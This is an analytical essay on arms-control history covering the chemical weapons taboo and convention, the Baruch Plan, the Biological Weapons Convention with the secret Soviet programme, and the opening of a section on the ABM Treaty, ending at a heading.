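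Some of the best evidence for a taboo comes from the Pacific, where Japan had no practical way to gas American cities. American troops used flamethrowers to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves, yet some on the Allied side thought it illegitimate to use gas for the same task. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. About 24 percent favoured using gas first against Japan, and another 67 percent favoured it only in retaliation. Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less willing to use gas at all.

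These soldiers overwhelmingly accepted retaliation with gas, which a strict taboo would have ruled out. Most still opposed using it first, even against an enemy that had already used gas in China. They may have objected on principle or to avoid being gassed themselves, and it is impossible to tell which from the percentages alone. Their commanders considered using gas in the planned invasion of Japan. Fear of reprisal remains the best single explanation for restraint between Britain and Germany, while military culture better explains why incidents did not escalate. The taboo probably raised the threshold for using gas without ruling it out.

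### Why the United States and Russia accepted abolition

Scharre and Lamberth think that restraint in the Second World War strengthened the norm, because states could now see gas as a weapon the great powers had not used even in a total war. But the United States and the Soviet Union continued to develop chemical weapons during the Cold War, and the United States kept its chemical stocks when it renounced biological weapons in 1969.

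Each superpower held gas largely to deter the other from using it. Each would have little reason to keep its stock if the other's were gone, so both could gain from abolition as long as neither could cheat. But gas is easy to make and store in secret, and many states would not go beyond the ban on first use without verification. According to Watts, better relations between Washington and Moscow made the necessary inspections feasible. In 1990 the two governments signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

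The Iran–Iraq War gave the United States and the Soviet Union another reason to give up chemical weapons. Gas was known as "the poor man's bomb" because a weak state could use it to hamper a far better equipped army. The two countries had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces, so they had more to fear from the spread of gas than they could gain by keeping their own. It is less certain how much this influenced leaders in Moscow. With the war in mind, governments met in Paris in 1989 and called for a new convention.

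A US government editorial on VOA, published after the last American stocks were gone, called them obsolete. It was written some thirty years after the decision, so it is weak evidence of what gas was worth at the time. The 1969 choice is better evidence, and suggests American leaders still saw some value in gas as a deterrent.

Abolition therefore counts against the idea that states give up only weak weapons, but it fits the idea that they give up weapons whose advantages cancel out when both sides use them. States also gave up using gas against opponents who could not reply in kind, where it would still have given them an advantage. This was a smaller sacrifice because the great powers had other ways to defeat such opponents, and public revulsion probably reduced it further.

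### Declared stockpiles and recent use

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bars its parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. It ended the right to retaliate in kind that states had reserved in 1925, and it required parties to destroy their stocks and production plants under inspection. The Convention entered into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections, which also cover the civilian chemical industry.

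On 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last chemical munition declared by any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention had 193 parties by then, and four states remained outside it. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, attributes the strength of the ban to the combination of monitoring and near-universal condemnation. She also thinks bans usually collapse once a technology becomes central to military power, and gas never became central.

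These figures cover only what governments declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and went on using gas. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors have found 26 problems with Syria's declarations since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme. In January, investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Assad's successors have cooperated with the inspectors, who in August verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

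Some poisonings don't require a stockpile of chemical weapons. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog, in his body when he died, and concluded that someone had poisoned him. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon under the convention.

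The chemical at issue in Ukraine is mostly CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW first confirmed CS in battlefield samples without saying which side had used it (The Moscow Times, 2025). Ukraine (2026) told the organisation's council that Russian drones drop gas grenades to force soldiers out of their shelters. By November it had counted more than 14,000 cases since 2022, according to a Reuters story in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

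Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using illegal munitions itself. Its envoy dismissed a 79-page Ukrainian report on a 2024 attack, saying it relied on a fabricated Telegram post (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW has a standing mandate to name perpetrators only in Syria, and its member states would have to approve a mandate for Ukraine.

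In 2025, Reuters reported Western intelligence findings that Russian troops were using tear gas to drive Ukrainians into the open and then firing on them. Used this way, the gas has military value even if it kills no one, and it works best against soldiers without masks. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep tear gas for their police, so an army does not need a secret stockpile to use it at the front.

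## The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to give it up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer, now known as the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in 1949.

In 1944, before the atomic bomb was finished, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Moscow about the project and open talks on joint control, but he made little impression on Roosevelt. Support for the idea grew after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a rare moment because influential people in the only state with the weapon seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

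### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in his department. Its instructions, reproduced in the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), were to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government". The committee left the drafting to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was also on the board.

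The consultants concluded that inspection alone would not work. Most of the steps that produce fuel for a power station also produce material for a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Governments could still do research and operate power stations with fuel from the Authority. A government that ran its own uranium plant would break the rules, whatever the plant was for.

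The report relied partly on denaturing, mixing another isotope into nuclear fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, soon said, correctly, that this was impractical.

The consultants also planned for the Authority to spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the Authority collapsed. They estimated that a government that seized the plants on its soil would need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs, during which other states could attack it with conventional weapons. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, says Acheson saw the scheme mainly as a warning device.

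### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Baruch as his negotiator largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. He also thought a warning was not enough, so he added punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech of 14 June, lists offences that range from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority, and calls for penalties that no great power could veto in the Security Council. The United States had itself insisted on the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter, because it would not let others order its forces into action.

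Under the plan, the United States would disarm last. Once the control system was working and punishments for violations were in place, it would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its knowledge of how to make them. Baruch set no date for these steps. He said a country needed "more than words" before it gave up "any winning weapons".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would punish violations under its own laws. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would work out how to make sure states complied. The veto would stay. In later talks the Soviet side accepted periodic inspections of declared plants, but it opposed stationing inspectors permanently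 in any country and proposed almost nothing to deal with hidden plants.

### Who disarms first

Lilienthal's consultants had not wanted a timetable, because they thought it would signal distrust, but Acheson's committee insisted on one. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in a single step, the Soviets would be stronger. Acheson thought the early stages would show whether other governments were acting in good faith, and the United States could stop if they were not.

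The report fixed only the first step, a survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Acheson's covering letter left the American government to decide when to stop making bombs. The Soviet Union had accepted the principle of stages in December 1945. Wu reports that it did so mainly in return for close ties between the new commission and the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto.

The table simplifies what each side would have had if the process had stopped at different points.

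| Point at which the process stops | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Bombs, plants and know-how | Large army, secret bomb programme |
| American order, after the ore survey | Bombs, plants, know-how and knowledge of Soviet ore | Large army, bomb programme, ore deposits no longer secret |
| American order, after the Authority takes over the plants | Bombs and know-how | Large army, no bomb programme |
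| Soviet order, after the destruction of the bombs | Know-how and nuclear material, no bombs | Large army, secret bomb programme |
| Either order, completed | Know-how, no bombs | Large army, no bombs |

Under the order of steps the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would have been most exposed just before the process was complete. It would have given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have had the least reason to finish, since the Soviets could no longer threaten to catch up quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the early stages, when the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then leave with little loss. The proposed survey of ore covered the whole world, but the American advantage lay in bombs and factories, which the survey would not have examined.

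Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same objection in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two advantages in bargaining, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its ore. Under the plan, it would have to give up both at once, and the United States would then decide whether to continue. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process.

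The Soviet sequence would have left the United States exposed after three months, with no bombs, no inspectors in the Soviet Union and a much smaller army. Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. The United States could have partly reversed the loss, because its engineers would still have known how to build bombs. In 1947 the Soviet delegates agreed that the nuclear material from dismantled weapons should be kept. The American delegate replied that this material was the real danger, and the two sides could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

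Negotiators can sometimes ease such a problem by having the two sides take small steps in turn. That was difficult here because much of what each side had to offer was information, which it could not take back. Once a survey had located the Soviet Union's ore, the country could not hide it again, and the United States could not withdraw know-how it had shared. The consultants' plan to spread plants among countries would have protected both sides once it was complete, but at the start all the operating plants were in the United States.

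### The vote and the Soviet test

At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to *International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's OSTI, the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the council sent the matter back to the commission. In May 1948 the commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate.

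The United States had very few bombs during these talks. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and American forces had trouble assembling and delivering the bombs. The stockpile's small size was secret, and a control agreement might have revealed it.

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945. In 1946 Soviet scientists were struggling with their first experimental reactor and with large-scale uranium separation. They tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. One American war plan had assumed that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956.

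### Why the plan failed

The bomb's military value gave the United States a strong reason to keep it. The small postwar American army could not defend Europe against a Soviet invasion, so the country had no good substitute for the bomb as a deterrent. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that if there were to be atomic weapons, America must have "the best, the biggest and the most". But officials disagreed about how valuable the weapons were. The army expected them to be useful without transforming war, and Byrnes had turned towards cooperation in late 1945 after finding that the monopoly did not help him in talks with the Soviets. The United States had so few bombs in stock that its leaders valued the weapon mostly for what they expected from it later.

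The monopoly made a ban even less attractive to them. In the earlier two-state example, a cancelling weapon is worth 3 to a state that holds it alone and −1 to each state when both hold it. If these are yearly figures, the monopoly lasts *T* years, and planners look *N* years ahead, the United States gets 3*T* − (*N* − *T*), or 4*T* − *N*, without a ban and 0 with one. It therefore gains from a ban only if its planners look more than four times as far ahead as they expect the monopoly to last.

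Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. With a four-year lead, the planners would have had to look more than sixteen years ahead to prefer a ban. Groves usually estimated twenty years, which raises the figure to eighty. Zaidi and Dafoe found that most policymakers looked little more than a decade ahead. The example's numbers are invented, but they show how a weapon that would give neither of two equally armed states an advantage can still be well worth keeping for a state that expects a long lead. Groves expected a long lead partly because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium.

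Stalin's hostility to inspectors was the other major obstacle. Gromyko said in July 1946 that the proposed inspections were incompatible with the sovereignty of states. The Soviet government also had a military reason for secrecy. Several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet territory, and inspectors might have supplied that information. Coe and Vaynman model this motive formally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, a state without a deal stays closed to monitoring because openness would weaken it in a conflict, even if everyone knows that it is arming.

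Soviet policy on inspection shifted slightly. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway doubts this meant Stalin wanted an agreement, since Stalin was also trying to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

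Baruch may have made an offer he expected the Soviets to refuse. The historian Shane Maddock has called the plan an "obvious propaganda ploy", and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude from the work of several historians that Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a further concession. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost any hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Historians say much the same of Gromyko's proposal, which Moscow did not expect the Americans to accept.

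The charge does not fit the consultants who wrote the original plan. By every indication they believed it could work, and their version already had the United States give up its bombs last. Baruch's main addition, the ban on vetoes, made the plan easier for the Soviet Union to refuse and gave the United States little protection. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch's insistence on the ban probably made the talks more hostile, but a more flexible negotiator would still have faced Stalin's bomb programme and the dispute over who disarmed first.

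### Military value among several causes

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. If Stalin would not have stopped his programme on any terms, the plan would have failed even under an American government eager to disarm. It would also have failed if Washington would not have given up its bombs, even if Stalin had welcomed inspectors. The outcome alone therefore cannot show how much military value mattered, because the plan would have failed even if that value had been quite different.

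The reasons people gave at the time are better evidence. Bush's argument about Soviet armies, Truman's remark about the gun and Groves's demand for supremacy all concern what the United States would lose in war or deterrence, and they were made before the plan failed. The other causes also depended partly on the bomb's value. If the bomb had been worth little, neither government would have cared much about the order of disarmament, and Stalin would have had less reason to rush to build one. He might still have objected to foreign inspectors, since he also had other reasons to distrust outsiders in the country.

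High military value did not always make agreement impossible. Zaidi and Dafoe list equality between the two powers in nuclear and conventional forces among the changes that might have saved international control. Such equality would have made an even bargain easier to find. In 1972, when the weapons were far more destructive and both sides had thousands, the superpowers agreed to cap their nuclear forces, though not to abolish them.

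## The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Biological weapons spread organisms that cause disease, or toxins, which are poisons that organisms produce. The United States had decided to destroy its stock more than two years earlier. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

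### The American arsenal and its field trials

In 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns, causing outbreaks. Britain had begun a programme in the 1930s because it feared a German attack, and the United States followed in 1942. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker tells this history in *Biological warfare* (2000), his Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's book *The Biology of Doom*. In 1944 Churchill asked the Americans for 500,000 anthrax bombs, to use if Hitler struck first. But Hitler took little interest in such weapons, and his scientists never produced a practical one.

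The American programme continued after the war. In 20 night-time trials in the mid-Pacific, which Tucker dates to 1964, an attack aircraft sprayed infectious bacteria upwind of five tugboats carrying caged monkeys. The boats formed a line reaching up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest trial, a cloud 32 miles long, large enough to cover a whole city, travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

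By the late 1960s the US Army had seven biological agents, which it loaded into bomblets and spray tanks and kept refrigerated in Arkansas. Anthrax, tularaemia and botulinum toxin were meant to kill, and the other four to make people too ill to fight.

### Nixon's decision of 1969

President Richard Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme just as it had begun to produce results. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating. The United States destroyed its stock over the next three years and kept only defensive research.

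Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan reconstruct the decision in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). The president's science advisers said the weapons acted slowly, had unreliable effects, did not keep long in storage, and added little to what nuclear weapons could already do. Pentagon officials disagreed among themselves, and two papers written there reached opposite conclusions about whether the weapons were useful.

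In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, summarised the arguments in a Top Secret paper. They accepted that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but judged that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

Much of the staff's case was that biological retaliation would be slow. After a biological attack, the United States would have to notice the outbreak, identify the attacker, strike back and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. The staff doubted that retaliation this slow would achieve anything. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably have made it redundant. Retaliation with gas, by contrast, would quickly force the enemy's troops into masks and protective clothing. A stock of gas could therefore deter a gas attack much more effectively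 than a stock of anthrax could deter an anthrax attack.

The staff saw one possible use for incapacitating agents, in a first strike on a poorly equipped "third world" enemy that could not retaliate. Italy and Japan had used gas against such opponents. But the staff expected serious political damage from such a strike, and almost nobody in the government wanted to plan for one.

Only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the armed services, opposed a purely defensive programme, but it is hard to tell from this how much they valued the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had lobbied against biological weapons inside the government since 1963, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that the chiefs disliked giving up anything because it set a precedent. He also says the Army's researchers had great trouble finding a service that would buy a biological weapon. Commanders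 wanted to know how many aircraft to send, which depended on the infectious dose. The researchers had good figures for tularaemia, because hundreds of volunteers had let themselves be infected and then taken antibiotics, but as far as Meselson knows, the Air Force still did not buy it. He was speaking more than fifty years later about a cause he had fought for, though his account fits the staff's description of a weapon without a clear use.

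Nixon also wanted to keep chemical weapons, and giving up biological ones made this easier. In mid-1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told his staff to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" because it lumped together two separate programmes. The document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* record this instruction, and Nixon made it official policy in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Tucker thinks Nixon may have hoped to deflect them while keeping the option to modernise the chemical arsenal, which held about 30,000 tons of agent and which the Pentagon considered more important than the biological one.

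### Whether the official reasons were true

In public, Nixon said that biological weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false". The field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of weather. None of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so none could have started an epidemic.

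Tucker finds it more plausible that American planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb." On his reading, Nixon renounced biological weapons to send those countries the misleading message that the weapons had little military use and were not worth the effort.

Meselson had been making a similar argument inside the government. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre, he asked why it made anthrax, and a colonel replied that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon. Meselson saw this as the best reason to stop making it. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it stood to lose if anyone introduced a cheap substitute. St Vincent had objected to Fulton's submarine bombs on the same grounds.

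If this was the motive, the United States gave up biological weapons partly because they might be too effective in other countries' hands. The case would then be weaker evidence that states abandon useless weapons. But the National Security Council's staff wrote their summary for a few senior officials, with no foreign audience to mislead, and they rated the weapons as poorly as Nixon did in public. They probably believed what they wrote, even if they exaggerated the technical defects.

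The field trials contradict only part of the official case. They showed that a cloud of bacteria could travel a long way on a steady breeze over open water and remain infectious. But people would still have fallen ill only after a delay. The American biological weapons were effective, but even perfect ones would have duplicated nuclear weapons, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal lost little by destroying its biological weapons. Britain had abandoned its own offensive programme in the 1950s, as it was acquiring nuclear weapons.

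Regis also calls biological weapons "exceedingly poor weapons" because a silent, invisible and slow attack lacks the display of force that might make an enemy surrender. Tucker disagrees. Veterans of the 1991 Gulf War described the threat of an Iraqi biological attack as one of the most stressful parts of their service, so an invisible weapon can also frighten people. Biological weapons are also suited to sabotage, since victims may think the outbreak is natural.

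### The toxin decision of 1970

Nixon's announcement left open what to do about toxins. Bacteria, plants and animals make these poisons, but chemists can synthesise some of them, so officials could classify them as either biological or chemical weapons. Staphylococcal enterotoxin B, a toxin in the American stock, was promising because it disabled people within hours and did not spread between people, and so lacked some of the faults that officials had found in living agents.

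As Meselson remembers it, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, and the State Department wanted to renounce all of them. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, favoured banning toxins made by organisms and allowing those made by chemists. Meselson pointed out that it would be hard to tell on a battlefield which kind an army had used.

Meselson sent Kissinger a paper on toxins with a section on the president's authority and credibility. The section borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial, which had asked in effect how Nixon could give up disease as a weapon and keep botulism. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins, however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that only this section of the paper had mattered to the president.

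Nixon's decision to give up toxin weapons shows that concern for reputation can outweigh some military value, as it had when Britain gave up the dum-dum bullet. But the decision is little evidence about weapons that leaders value highly. The Joint Chiefs seem to have wanted to keep a line of research open rather than to meet an immediate need, and by Kissinger's account Nixon did not much care about toxins.

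### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already drafted a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but accepted a separate treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975.

The parties promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no justification for peaceful or protective purposes. They also gave up munitions for delivering these agents and toxins. The rule depends on purpose because the same bacteria can be used to test a vaccine or fill a bomb. The text does not explicitly forbid use in war, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already covered.

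The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Cross (2021) reports that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept inspections for either chemical or biological weapons. James Leonard, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, called it a "gentleman's agreement".

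American leaders could accept a treaty without inspections because they had already decided to disarm without any treaty. They saw little military value in biological weapons, as with the weak weapon in the two-state example, so the risk of Soviet cheating was no reason to keep the stock. The treaty might also restrain some other governments. If the United States had valued biological weapons as highly as nuclear ones, it would have had far more reason to insist on inspections.

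Meselson credits a Soviet negotiator with an argument for unverifiable bans. The negotiator imagined a committee deciding whether to start a secret programme, with the generals in favour and a foreign ministry official asking what would happen if the other side found out. A treaty strengthens the official's objection, because discovery would show that the head of state had lied. Such objections did not stop the Soviet Union from running a secret programme.

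### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In a history published in 2012, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a massive expansion that began around the time the treaty was signed. The Federation of American Scientists' notice of their book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation has undertaken. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the programme continued in Russia at least into the 1990s.

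In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Meselson, who had done much to end the American programme, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. He changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992 and found that the victims had been downwind of the plant. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the treaty came into force. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

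Historians know more about the weapons Moscow built than about its reasons for building them. Russia has kept the military archives closed, so the main witnesses are defectors and former scientists. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, said that planners assigned contagious diseases such as smallpox and plague to distant cities, and other agents to targets behind the front line. An epidemic on another continent was less likely to reach Soviet troops, which weakens the common objection that such weapons endanger their users. In 1969, the US National Security Council's staff had called Soviet use of biological weapons alongside nuclear weapons in an all-out war a "credible but tenuous threat".

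Soviet leaders also expected the weapons to improve, whereas the American judgement of 1969 concerned existing agents. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others persuaded them that genetic engineering would produce better agents, such as bacteria that resist antibiotics. The scientists had their own interest in the idea, since military money could revive their field, which Stalin's support for the quack geneticist Trofim Lysenko had badly damaged.

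Suspicion may have added to this, since many Soviet officials did not believe that the United States had really ended its weapons programme. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States encouraged this suspicion by using double agents to pass on false reports of a secret American programme, apparently to make Moscow waste money. If the reports reached Soviet decision-makers, they would have undercut Nixon's message that the weapons were useless.

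Both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals, which made biological weapons equally redundant for each. Their different choices must have come from something else, such as their war plans, their expectations of new science or the influence of the people who would run the programme. This makes restraint hard to predict from a weapon's characteristics. An analyst in 1972 who knew everything in the American files would have concluded that biological weapons had little value, and would have been wrong about how the Soviet Union saw them.

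Regis calls Nixon's decision naive because the Soviet Union went on cheating. Tucker considers this too harsh and believes many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. Nobody can check that claim directly, but the weapons did not spread as widely as many people had feared. Iraq, which had signed the convention but not yet ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them.

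### Accusations of cheating today

The United States still accuses Russia of breaking the treaty. In its annual compliance report of April 2021, it stated explicitly for the first time that Russia had an offensive programme. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, notes that the United States made no formal complaint under the treaty. The 2025 compliance report (State Department, 2025) has separate sections on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to The Washington Times (2025), the State Department warned in it that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran raised concerns, and that the Chinese military had continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses.

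Russia denies having biological weapons or an illegal programme, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*. Any country with a large pharmaceutical industry has equipment and skills it could use to make weapons, so outsiders cannot easily check either the accusation or the denial.

Russia has also made accusations. In 2022 it took a complaint about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine to the Security Council, which rejected Russia's call for an investigation. In May 2026 its ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* supports the charge by citing Germany's failure to submit its annual transparency report in 2026, for the first time in 40 years. A missing report is poor evidence of a weapons programme, but the treaty has no inspectors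 whom Germany could invite to settle the matter.

The poisoning of Alexei Navalny with epibatidine illustrates the same gap, the biological convention's lack of inspectors. Epibatidine is a toxin, so both the biological and chemical conventions cover it, and *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) discusses the case under the biological one. But the Washington think tank FDD (2026) called for an investigation inside Russia by the OPCW, which carries out inspections under the chemical convention.

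### The talks on verification

In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States withdrew. American officials argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose business and defence secrets. Meselson, who had joined the American delegation at one of the meetings, blames the pharmaceutical industry's trade association for assuming that its members would object. He later asked Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, who said the industry would welcome visits to its factories. It would not open its research laboratories, where it kept its valuable secrets, and this exception matters because a weapons programme also begins in a laboratory.

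The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to prepare proposals for their next review conference, due in 2027. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

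By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report. This figure overstates their progress because no state has to stand by its agreement to one part if the whole report fails. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned that the whole process might implode without a deal in December. Some delegates had begun to wonder whether a different forum would be better for strengthening controls. *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Richard Guthrie's report for CBW Events, suggests the Geneva Protocol as the obvious choice.

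The last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that artificial intelligence was making biological weapons easier to obtain. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that he urged delegates to reach consensus that week. He also listed the convention's gaps, including the lack of any way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The draft report would not close that gap by itself, because its passages on verification mostly set out topics for later talks, which would still have to agree on whom inspectors could visit and what they could see.

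## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, six weeks after their countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all of their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles, and they signed a temporary cap on offensive missiles at the same time. An ABM system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. Many American officials wanted one, and the Soviet Union was already building one around Moscow. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

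### Interceptors against warheads and decoys

A missile defence protects a country's cities, but it also weakens its rival's deterrent, because a country that can stop most of the missiles fired back at it has less to fear from striking first. The rival is therefore likely to add warheads until enough can get through again. The cost of doing so depends on the price of a warhead compared with the price of stopping one.

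Suppose an attacker has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and wants to be sure that 100 warheads can reach their targets. The defender buys 200 interceptors at 5 units each, for a total of 1,000 units. It fires two at every incoming object, and for simplicity two always destroy it. A new missile costs the attacker 8 units, 6 for the missile and its silo and 2 for the warhead. A decoy, a light dummy that looks like a warhead on radar, costs half a unit.

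| How the attacker gets 100 warheads through again | Cost to attacker | Cost of the defence it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Builds 100 more missiles | 800 | 1,000 |
| Builds 20 more missiles and sends four decoys with each warhead | 400 | 1,000 |
| Puts a second warhead on each existing missile | 200 | 1,000 |

When the attacker uses decoys, the defender faces 600 objects and can engage only 100. On average, 20 of those 100 are real warheads, so 100 of the 120 warheads get through. To stop everything, the defender would have to buy another 1,000 interceptors for 5,000 units.

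The cheapest option in the table relies on MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The attacker pays only for warheads, not for new missiles or silos. Whichever option the attacker chooses, the defender has spent 1,000 units and is as exposed as before. If a warhead cost more than the interceptors needed to stop it, the defender could stay ahead by outspending the attacker.

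### McNamara's estimates

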